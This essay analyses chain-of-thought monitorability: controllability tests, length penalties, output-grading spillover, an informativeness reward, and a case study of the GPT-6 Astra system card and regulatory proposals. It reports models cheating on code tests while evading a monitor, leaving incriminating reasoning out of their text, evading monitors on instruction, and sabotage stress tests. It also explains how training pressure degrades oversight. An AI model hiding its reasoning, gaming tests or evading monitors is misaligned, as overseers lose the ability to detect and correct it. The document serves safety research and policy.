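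Findings on controllability also seemed encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning. A model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to each sentence. The score is the share of chains that comply. Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, and their chains often included a remark that the model was breaking the instruction, followed by further violations. Larger models scored somewhat higher, and longer reasoning lowered the scores. The score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

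Eight months later, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The two results are compatible because reinforcement learning can reward very different things. The OLMo run rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, not following instructions about the style of the reasoning. Commercial training presumably also includes many tasks that reward following instructions closely, and this could carry over to the reasoning. Training on text written by earlier models may have a similar effect if that text includes reasoning that follows instructions. These explanations are guesses, but the differing results are reason enough not to use the effect of one training recipe to predict that of another.

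Models also differ a great deal by developer. In October, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher controllability than any newer model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because CoT-Control didn't exist yet.

Controllability is a rather distant proxy for monitorability. A chain of thought in lowercase is as easy to read as any other, so a model could always obey an instruction to reason in lowercase without hiding anything. CoT-Control also tests whether a model can follow a user's instruction, not whether it would alter its reasoning for its own purposes. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, citing Google DeepMind, gives Gemini 4 Argon as an example of the difference between controllability and monitorability. The model generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to.

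A low score doesn't guarantee much either, because a model that can't deliberately reshape its text may still omit things that training never gave it a reason to write. The two proxies are therefore more informative together than separately. A model can deliberately keep a step out of the text only if it can do the step silently and can stop itself from writing it. A model without the first ability can't reach the answer if it leaves the step out, and a model without the second tends to write the step anyway. An overseer loses both protections only when both scores are high, and even then the model may write out its reasoning by default.

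### Pressure for short reasoning

Written reasoning takes time and money to generate, so developers often reward models for keeping it short. In a simple scheme, an attempt earns 1 point for a right answer and loses $\lambda$ points for every token. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 87% of the time with 500. With $\lambda = 0.00005$, the long version earns $0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$ on average and the short one $0.87 - 0.025 = 0.845$, so training favours the short one. It would favour the long one only if $\lambda$ were below 0.00002.

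A penalty like this trains the model to drop any text that contributes less to its success than the penalty for writing it. Text that only a monitor needs is dropped first, because it contributes nothing to the model's success, followed by steps the model can do silently.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* measures the result on GPT-OSS-120B, using a gentler penalty that depends on whether the answer is right. After 200 training steps, the model's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond fell from an average of 71 sentences to 24. A second model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

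| Questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam questions) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The model dropped two thirds of its sentences, but the judge's rating fell by only about 0.3 points, so much of what disappeared was probably repetition. That fits the earlier finding that many steps in long chains can be removed without harming the answer. However, the judge rated whether the text explained the answer, not whether it mentioned a particular influence that an overseer cares about. The loss of such mentions could be larger.

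A model can shorten its chains of thought by dropping repetition, writing the same steps more tersely, or doing some steps silently, so shorter text doesn't prove that the model is doing more reasoning silently. Testing the model without chain of thought before and after the compression helps to tell these apart. If its score on these tests rises while the chains shrink, the model has probably learned to do more silently. If the score stays flat, the model has probably only become more concise, although it could still be doing steps silently in the middle of a chain that it couldn't do silently at the start.

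Developers can deliberately train a model to reason silently by gradually removing steps from the solutions it is trained on. Suppose a problem has three steps: 23 + 48 = 71, then 71 × 2 = 142, then 142 − 17 = 125. The developer first trains the model on solutions that show all three results. In the next stage, the solutions leave out 71, so the model has to go straight from the question to 142. In the last stage, they also leave out 142, and the model writes only 125. At each new stage, the model has to learn to do only one more step silently, which is much easier than learning to skip all the written steps at once.

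Meta trained Coconut in a similar way, replacing written steps with hidden ones in stages. This can work, at least on arithmetic, where Coconut came to depend on its hidden steps. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers still limits how much reasoning the model can learn to do silently. A length penalty could unintentionally have the same effect as Coconut's training, because it also rewards a model for dropping each step it has just learned to do silently.

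Follow-up questions can recover some of the lost information. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" with their earlier reasoning still in context. Monitors did better when they could read the models' reasoning about the follow-up, especially for models that had originally written little. Reading only the follow-up answer helped less.

### Pressure on the text itself

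A developer could also have a monitor score the chain of thought during training and reward the model for reasoning that looks good. Whether this does harm depends on how the reward for the text relates to the reward for the answer. If text that scores well also leads to right answers, both rewards reinforce useful reasoning. But if the best answers depend on thoughts that the monitor penalises, the model gains by still using those thoughts without writing them. Several experiments have found that when the rewards conflict in this way, enough pressure can teach a model to keep misbehaving while writing less about it.

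For this reason, OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure to the reasoning of its leading models. It later found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, though not GPT-5.5. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

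That reading seems fair, because a grader that sees the reasoning by mistake may still base most of its score on the answer, which puts little pressure on the text. But the investigation had to use the same tests that might miss a subtle change, so finding no clear effect is weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were known to be sensitive.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes only some of the training pressure on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which grading only the final output can still affect the reasoning. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may also start to produce safe-looking reasoning. The answer also depends on the reasoning before it, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede high-scoring answers.

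In an invented example of the second route, a grader sees only final answers and rewards them less often when they sound unsure. Out of 100 attempts at a question, 40 include doubts in the reasoning and earn the reward half the time, while the other 60 include none and earn it 80% of the time. The average reward is 0.68. Common training methods reinforce an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average. Attempts with doubts score 0.18 below the average as a group, so they become less likely, while those without score 0.12 above it and become more likely. Doubts gradually disappear from the reasoning, even though the grader never sees it.

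The paper introduces a mitigation for each route, and with these the models did better on monitorability and task performance together. A developer's promise not to grade the chain of thought is worthwhile, but training can still change the text through spillover, so someone still has to measure it.

### Rewarding text that is informative

Training can also push in the opposite direction. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a prompt $X$, a chain of thought $Z$ and an output $O$,

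$$I(O;Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose that, on a certain coding task, a model tampers with the tests half the time. Someone who knows only the prompt then has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will tamper. If reading the chain of thought lets them predict it with 90% confidence, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the chain provides 0.53 bits about the tampering.

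Anwar and colleagues show that a chain of thought must carry some information about the output to be monitorable, but that this isn't enough because the monitor may be unable to extract that information. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a faithful explanation in French for a monitor that can't read French.

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by some of the same researchers, turns this quantity into a reward for an extra stage of training that needs no labels and no monitor, and so gives the model no particular monitor to evade. The model answers each prompt $n$ times, which gives $n$ pairs of a chain $z_i$ and an output $o_i$. If $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens, the reward for pair $i$ is

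$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big)\right]$$

For example, if a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the three other chains, the average is 0.3 and the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. If every chain made the output equally likely, the reward would be zero, because a reader couldn't tell from the chain which output was coming.

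The most informative quarter of the chains get the same capped reward, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. The model is also penalized for changing which outputs follow from a given chain. Otherwise, it could raise its reward by inventing a private code in which an innocent phrase stands for a particular output.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tests the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative:

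| How the reasoning was degraded | Measure | Degraded | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty (GPT-OSS-120B, 200 steps) | Monitorability on GPQA-Diamond, out of 4 | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Reward for passing code tests without alerting a monitor (Qwen2.5-7B) | Share of remaining cheats the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Training on documents about concealing product defects and being monitored (GPT-OSS-120B) | Share of remaining deceptive replies the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

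The repaired GPT-OSS-120B in the first row kept 80% of its token savings and regained 56% of the lost score. On AIME, which is further from the training questions, it regained only 24%. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability therefore overstates the result for this model.

In the second row, rewarding longer reasoning until the chains were just as long brought the monitor's catch rate to 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. The model's behaviour changed even more than its text, with the share of programs that cheated falling from 86% to 27%. Given the monitor's catch rates, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. But the 37.4% catch rate covers a much smaller set of cheats than the 1.4% rate, and those cheats may have been easier to spot from the start.

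The objective could reward a model for just copying its answer into its reasoning. When the researchers deleted the copies they detected, monitorability hardly changed. They also applied the method to models that had not been degraded, and monitors got better at predicting whether a reply to a harmful request would be safe. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% while the reasoning became shorter.

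These results don't show that silent reasoning moved into the text. A model could settle on an answer in its activations and then state it at the start of its reasoning. A reader could then predict the output very well but learn nothing about how the model reached it. To test whether the written reasoning affected the answer, the researchers counted chains with at least one passage that clearly changed the answer's probability. On GPQA-Diamond, the share rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5% for the ordinary model and from 37.4% to at most 41.9% for the compressed one. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so these increases could be due to chance. On the safety tests, the text's causal influence on the answer didn't grow. The monitors did better mainly because fewer chains contained a plan to comply that the model then didn't carry out.

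It is also unknown whether the gains persist under further training, in models that try to evade monitoring, or as models get better at working without text. Extending the method to agents that take many actions in a row would require a lot of compute, because the method has to score each output against every other chain for the same prompt.

### Comparing checkpoints

Published comparisons between models rarely identify which pressure caused a change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, some faster than the institute expected. But each new model differs from the last in pretraining, design and reinforcement learning at once, so the cause is hard to isolate.

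A developer can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in training, and give each one the same tests. Useful points are the end of pretraining, the start and end of reinforcement learning, and before and after any stage that penalises length. If the no-CoT score jumps during pretraining and the monitorability score drops only after the length penalty, the two changes probably have different causes and need different remedies.

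Even then, a checkpoint that is better at everything can look as if its reasoning has moved inside. Suppose checkpoint A is the invented model from earlier, which solves 90 of 100 problems with written reasoning and 36 without. Checkpoint B comes later in the same run:

| | A | B, same problems | B, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with reasoning | 90 | 96 | 90 |
| Solved without reasoning | 36 | 60 | 38 |
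| Points lost without text | 54 | 36 | 52 |

B can do far more silently than A on the same problems, but on problems as hard for B as those were for A, it depends on its text almost as much as A did. An overseer who worries about a particular dangerous task should compare the models on that task, to learn whether the newer one can now do it without writing. Someone who wants to know whether silent ability is growing faster than overall ability should compare the models on problems they solve equally often with written reasoning, which means giving the stronger model harder problems.

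Length needs the same care, since longer chains are generally easier to monitor. Suppose A has a monitorability score of 0.70 with 2,000 tokens per answer, while B scores 0.60 with 1,000. The tester can run B at a higher reasoning effort until it also writes 2,000 tokens. If it then scores 0.70, the shorter text explains the whole drop, and the developer can undo it by using the higher effort. If it scores only 0.62, something else has changed in what the model writes. The report should still include the unadjusted 0.60 if users will run the model at its default length.

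The same monitor should score every checkpoint, because switching to a better one would raise the scores of later checkpoints. Some behaviours become too rare to measure as training proceeds. When this happens in one model, Guan and colleagues drop the evaluation for every model in the comparison, so that the averages cover the same tests. Averages can also hide a poor result, so it is worth publishing the score for each evaluation separately. In one of their sycophancy tests, monitorability was very low although most other scores were good.

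To establish a cause, the developer has to start two runs from the same checkpoint and change one thing. Google did something close to this for a small run in which training put direct pressure on the reasoning. According to its safety card, as quoted by Cheng, Google used a comparable run without that pressure to check whether the pressure was responsible. Repeating each run with a different random seed would show how much scores vary by chance, but this is usually too expensive at the scale of the leading models.

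Outsiders can't do any of this without the checkpoints. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. Guan, Wang and colleagues have already released some of the tools. Their *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) includes most of their datasets, the code for g-mean² and a filter that makes the intervention tests less sensitive to noise. A developer who uses public tests has to keep them out of the training data, or later checkpoints may score better just because they were trained on the questions.

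## Reading several measures together: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The accompanying *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) details how well overseers can monitor the model, compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The results are mixed, and OpenAI and its critics disagree about what caused them.

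### What OpenAI and AISI found

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon on competition mathematics (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Controllability, chains of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, a separate test (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Monitorability from the reasoning alone (OpenAI) | Higher at most lengths | Lower, but the gap narrows in long chains |
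| Monitorability from actions and answers alone (OpenAI) | Lower | Higher |
| Monitorability from everything together (OpenAI) | Higher at most lengths | Lower at most lengths |

The monitorability results come mostly from evaluations that Guan and colleagues designed. Monitorability drops when the monitor reads only the reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of that drop to shorter chains, which often leave out the evidence the monitor needs, and to more empty or nearly empty chains. Empty chains alone can lower the catch rate substantially. If a monitor catches 90% of cases when there is text to read and none when there isn't, raising the share of empty chains from 10% to 30% lowers its catch rate from 81% to 63%, even though the remaining text is as informative as before.

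OpenAI ran both models at several levels of reasoning effort to compare chains of equal length. In long chains, the gap largely disappeared on a sabotage test, on impossible coding tasks and on health questions with missing evidence. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on health questions where the prompt included a patient's opinion. In these two tests, the material OpenAI had added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of that material.

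Astra's final answers to the same health questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor reading only the reasoning could miss an influence that the answer stated. These acknowledgments account for part of Astra's better score when the monitor sees only actions and answers. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains on that measure to the monitor's mistakes about Sol, so those gains don't show that Astra's actions are easier to interpret.

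Scores rose by about 45 points on both controllability tests, but that is nearly a fourfold increase on OpenAI's test and less than twofold on AISI's, so "four times as controllable" would be a misleading summary. In one of OpenAI's two examples, Astra was told to alternate capital and small letters, and it wrote out a full physics calculation that way. In the other, it was told not to think about a trivia question, and it described sunlight on a wooden desk before giving the right answer. The whole calculation is still visible in the first example. The second shows none of how Astra reached its answer, which was possible only because Astra could recall the answer without writing.

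AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol. People can generally follow its reasoning, but it contains more unclear phrases. This complicates the comparisons at equal length, because 1,000 tokens from Astra may cover more reasoning than 1,000 from Sol. When OpenAI instructed the models to evade monitors, Astra did so more successfully than Sol, but it showed no sign of being able to disguise the reasoning needed for a hard task as unrelated text.

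### How solid is the half-hour horizon?

The rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about 3.1 doublings. At the overall rate Ward and colleagues found, one doubling every 373 days, it would take over three years. At their fastest rate for any one subject, it would take about two years.

AISI warned that it had little time for testing and that contamination may have inflated the estimate. As a rough calculation, suppose Astra's true horizon were 6 minutes and its success fell with difficulty as in the earlier worked example ($b = 1$). It would then solve about 9% of half-hour problems. To reach 50%, it would need to have memorised about 45% of them, or about a third with the flatter slope ($b = 0.5$). Contamination on that scale isn't impossible for published competition problems, but a few leaked questions couldn't produce the whole jump.

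OpenAI's own tests support the direction of the change. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave no room to write out steps in the reply. OpenAI does not plan to offer this mode to customers, so the result is harder for outsiders to check.

New results appeared in December in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the technical report behind it, by Taylor and colleagues. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article with figures from that work, Astra's horizon is about 40 minutes, while the longest for any model AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The new estimate for Astra is about 30% higher than September's. The jump from earlier models looks slightly smaller, about 6.7 times instead of 8.6, because Astra is now compared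 with the best earlier model rather than Sol.

The December figure therefore confirms that Astra is far ahead of earlier models and raises the estimate. It doesn't settle whether contamination played a part, because both estimates come from the same institute and from mathematics problems, so leaked questions could have inflated both. Problems written after Astra's training data was collected would be a better test. AISI could also run Greenblatt's check for memorised answers, which tests whether success falls as problems get harder.

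The December findings on controllability describe a wider trend in which recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网科技 notes, AISI limits this finding to explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

### The dispute over the design

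The debate about Astra began before anyone outside OpenAI had the measurements. At the start of September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth and would reveal less of its thinking. Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Ryan Greenblatt said the news might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt added that the looping seemed limited, and was most concerned that OpenAI or others would scale it up until models reasoned almost entirely in activations.

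Within hours, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computation depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some critics then withdrew their strongest claims. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true. He then wrote that the design was less bad than it had seemed and apparently added only a little serial depth, but he still urged companies to go no further in that direction.

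That was a reasonable correction. Pachocki's bound rules out a design that feeds hidden states back at every token, but it still allows Astra to be much deeper than its predecessor, Sol. If Sol had half the depth of GPT-4 and Astra had twice the depth of GPT-4, both would satisfy the bound, and Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

Pachocki's position was awkward for another reason. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. The system card did report it, and at length. Then Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, agreed with the critics that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading chains of thought, and gave three causes:

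- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and tool calls. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the line between the text they grade and the text they leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

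The second item restates the controllability result more than it explains it. The other two are real candidates, and neither involves recurrent depth.

### Five explanations

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, describes big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so several possible causes changed at the same time.

OpenAI mainly attributes the decline in monitorability to general capability. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and working on the causes of the rise in controllability, said the decline came from a jump in intelligence, not from the architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. Controllability and no-CoT ability have risen together across several generations of OpenAI's models, which supports this view. Astra is also much more capable in general, scoring 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. But its no-CoT horizon is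 far above the earlier trend, and general capability can explain that only if the underlying ability also jumped well above its trend. Critics also point out that nobody seems to have predicted such a large fall in monitorability.

The architecture is most relevant to the horizon, and the November study by OpenAI linked some architectural changes to stronger reasoning without text. It doesn't explain controllability well, because controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, while the design presumably stayed the same. The system card expresses confidence that architectural changes didn't cause the extra controllability. That statement doesn't cover the horizon, where the critics' case is strongest. Even a modest increase in depth could matter there, since nobody has established how many minutes of human work a given number of extra steps adds to the horizon.

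Training data could have contributed. Astra may have learned from more text about how AI companies read chains of thought, and from more reasoning written by earlier models, which the November study linked to controllability. Neither would obviously help a model solve half-hour mathematics problems silently, unless the training data also contained the problems.

Reinforcement learning is the explanation with the best direct evidence for the rise in controllability, because OpenAI saw the score increase during Astra's training, which hadn't happened with its previous models. In March, OpenAI had reported the opposite for a small open model. Reinforcement learning could also explain the short chains if it rewarded brevity. It explains the horizon less well, since the November study linked silent ability to pretraining and architecture.

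Inadvertent pressure on the text would explain why the chains omit incriminating evidence. Critics noticed that the largest drops came in tests where a candid chain of thought would count against the model. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place, but spillover from graded answers is still possible, and Pachocki's first cause is close to that. However, pressure on the text wouldn't enable a model to solve harder problems without any text. The health questions also fit this explanation badly, because Astra's answers became more open about the patient's opinion, and spillover from them should have made the reasoning more open too.

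| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Plot the no-CoT horizon against base-model perplexity for OpenAI's models | Astra lies on the line through the earlier models |
| Architecture | Train two smaller models on the same data with equal compute, one of them looped | Only the looped model gains a longer horizon |
| Training data | Repeat a run without model-written reasoning or text about monitoring | Controllability falls and the horizon stays the same |
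| Reinforcement learning | Start several runs from one checkpoint with different tasks and rewards | Controllability and length depend on the mix |
| Pressure on the text | Repeat a run while preventing rewards for the answer from changing the reasoning | The reasoning reveals more at the same accuracy and length |

Only a developer can run most of these experiments at a relevant scale. Redwood Research proposes that companies show outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would also run their own experiments and publish their findings, with trade secrets removed.

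For now, the evidence fits two causes better than one. Better pretraining, perhaps helped by the loops, probably gave Astra more silent ability, while reinforcement learning gave it more control over its text. The greater silent ability could also explain the shorter chains, since a model that can do more steps silently has less need to write them. AISI's December findings fit this division. Controllability has been rising across recent models, but no earlier model had a horizon close to Astra's, so the horizon needs an explanation more specific to Astra. It is still unclear how much of the horizon is due to the loops.

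### What each measure would have suggested alone

| Measure | Mistaken conclusion | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | Silent reasoning has hardly changed since GPT-4 | AISI's no-CoT horizon for Astra is 8.6 times Sol's |
| No-CoT horizon | Astra no longer needs to write out hard reasoning | OpenAI found mathematics problems on which Astra needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens |
| Monitorability at medium effort | Astra's written reasoning has become much less honest | In long chains of equal length, much of the gap disappears |
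| Monitorability in long chains only | An overseer loses almost nothing | At medium effort, Astra writes much less and scores lower on almost every test |
| Monitorability from actions alone | Astra is easier to oversee than Sol | A monitor that sees everything does worse with Astra at most lengths |
| Controllability | Astra routinely disguises its reasoning | The test measures whether Astra follows instructions about its text, not what it does unprompted |

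In September, people nearly made the first two mistakes. Some critics heard that Astra looped its layers and inferred that it reasoned mostly in hidden states. Anyone who read no further than Pachocki's reply could have concluded that the alarm was baseless, but the system card soon showed a substantial decline in monitorability.

A tester with time for only two measures should probably choose a no-CoT test and a monitorability test at several levels of effort. The monitorability test shows what the model leaves out of its text, while the no-CoT test shows what it could leave out. These two tests would not have been enough to judge Astra as an agent on long tasks. AISI couldn't complete its agentic tests of monitorability before the release, and in September it made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

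## Whether oversight rules should require or reward written reasoning

OpenAI itself decided how to test Astra's monitorability and how much of a decline to accept, and outsiders first learned of the model's design from a news report. A regulator could instead require developers to report such changes, ban certain designs, require extra safeguards, or apply lighter rules to companies whose models reason in text. Each of these rules needs a measurement, and when a release depends on that measurement, the developer has a reason to push for a favorable result.

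### What developers already report and promise

The European Union already has a reporting duty that mentions chains of thought. Its AI Act makes companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. The European Commission (2025), in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and one that involves less paperwork than the alternatives. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part that matters here. A company that signs it agrees to the following:

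- It gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. It may redact only what national security law requires.
- The report describes the model's architecture at a high level and explains how it differs from the company's other models.
- The report covers material changes in the risks that affect how to assess and manage them. One example is information about whether safeguards work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".
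- If the company needs more time, it can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim report that already covers those changes.
- The AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the architecture, which the company must keep for at least ten years after release.

Constantin describes the code as turning the 2025 request by Korbak and colleagues into a filing. That is broadly right, but the filing is looser than the request. Legibility appears only as an example, with no test or number attached. Legibility is also only part of the problem, since people can generally follow what Astra writes and the larger concern is what it leaves out. The wider wording about safeguards should cover omissions too, at least where a company relies on a chain-of-thought monitor. The public sees at most a summary with commercial secrets removed.

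OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's list of signatories doesn't include Meta, which designed Coconut, or the Chinese developers of Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act if it covers their models, but they can show compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, examine models and recall them began on 2 August 2026. That was about a month before the argument over Astra.

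Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards and use them in decisions about training and release. For example, a company might return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability fell during training, or explain in the system card why it had adopted a design whose reasoning people can't read. They accepted that a training method that greatly improved a model's behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability. They also warned that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out better safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum similarly considers the harm to monitoring a significant drawback of silent-reasoning designs, but one consideration among many.

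In March, Korbak, Carroll, Baker and colleagues announced that OpenAI's system cards would report controllability alongside monitorability, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In Astra's system card, OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI didn't specify in the card what the limit was, how it would measure it or who would judge, so outsiders couldn't tell from the card whether the next model had crossed it. Korbak and several others responded to the Astra news by calling for a commitment shared by all the leading developers.

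### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | What it would measure | Who could check | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Serial depth, and silent ability relative to overall ability | An auditor who interviews staff or runs tests | Omit a prototype, or test silent ability half-heartedly |
| Cap on serial depth | Depth, or whether silent chains can grow without limit | An auditor who knows the design, before training starts | Call hidden states readable, or spread silent work across many agents |
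| Limit on no-CoT ability, with extra safeguards above it | Success without written reasoning, preferably on dangerous tasks | An evaluator with a version that answers directly | Train the model to do badly when it has to answer at once |
| Rewards for reasoning in text | What a monitor catches, and whether the answer depends on the text | The regulator's own evaluators | Train the model to write text that scores well on known tests |

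Redwood Research worked out a disclosure rule in September. It would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally, whereas the EU report is due when a model goes on the market. Companies would publish the depth of their most widely used models and the largest depth among models with more than trivial use. They would also publish their counting method and apply it to open-weight models, so a method that understates depth would understate it for those models too.

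Redwood Research thinks verifiers may not need to see the architecture if they can interview employees and whistleblowers can contact them. That seems plausible for checking a simple fact, such as whether a model feeds its hidden states back, because many engineers would know if the company lied, but it is a weaker check on an exact number.

Redwood Research also suggests comparing a model's silent ability with its overall ability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose that in past models, each 10-point rise in the overall index came with a 6-point rise in the index measured without written reasoning. If a new design adds 5 points overall, the past trend implies a 3-point rise without reasoning. If the actual rise is 9 points, the design has added 6 points of silent ability beyond what general progress would explain. A company could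 do this calculation on small models before committing to a large one. The result depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the silent ability, so Redwood recommends substantial fine-tuning on similar tasks first.

The proposal also calls for the outside reviews to happen about every six months and include stress tests. In one test, a model does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it. The testers start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, then train the model to evade the monitor. Each company would publish a policy on designs that allow more silent reasoning and disclose roughly how much of its research goes into them. Disclosure wouldn't ban these designs, but it would have quickly settled much of what people argued about in September.

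A cap on serial depth can be checked early, because anyone who knows a model's design can calculate its depth before training, when changing course is still easy. Choosing the cap is difficult because the calculated depth can depend on disputed choices about what to count, as it does for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DiffusionGemma. A rule against silent chains that grow with the length of the text would avoid some of these disputes, because feeding back 1,000 hidden states multiplies the depth by about 1,000 under any counting method. That rule would still need care with borderline designs like Kimi-K3. Agents that share parts of their caches could also communicate silently with little increase in depth, as Redwood Research notes.

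A limit on no-CoT ability addresses overseers' worry that a model could cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a developer who relies on reading the chain of thought must first show that the model can't do this. Under such a rule, a company could rely on its chain-of-thought monitor if its model stayed below the limit. If the model exceeded the limit, the company would also need safeguards such as tighter permissions or a proven monitor for activations.

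The limit should depend on how the company will use the model, since an agent that can try many times needs a stricter one. Checking the limit requires access and time, and outsiders had little of either with Astra. The EU code, as written, sets a better standard. Evaluators get chains of thought, activations and a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and the code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations.

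Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposes an outcome-based rule in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. "Neuralese" is slang for reasoning in hidden states instead of words. A company could use a model internally only if the model failed to commit sophisticated sabotage undetected, even when testers tried hard to make it succeed. The monitor could use any method the company uses in practice, including reading activations. A company that failed the test could improve its monitor or undo whatever had made the model harder to read. Hubinger suggests starting with something weaker, such as a joint statement or a transparency rule.

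One critic in the same discussion replies that this test comes too late. By the time a company runs it, people have spent months on the model and want to release it, and they will argue over whether the testers tried too hard or a patched monitor is now good enough. Retraining is so expensive that the company will look for a partial fix. Hubinger answers that people can more easily get a design dropped once they have clear evidence against it. The critic responds that the evidence may not arrive in time. A new architecture might barely change silent ability at first but make it grow faster with each generation, and the company could depend on the design before anyone noticed. For architecture, the critic's argument seems stronger, because a design is hard to reverse and easy to describe in advance. For training pressure on the text, an outcome test makes more sense, since a company can sometimes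 go back to an earlier checkpoint.

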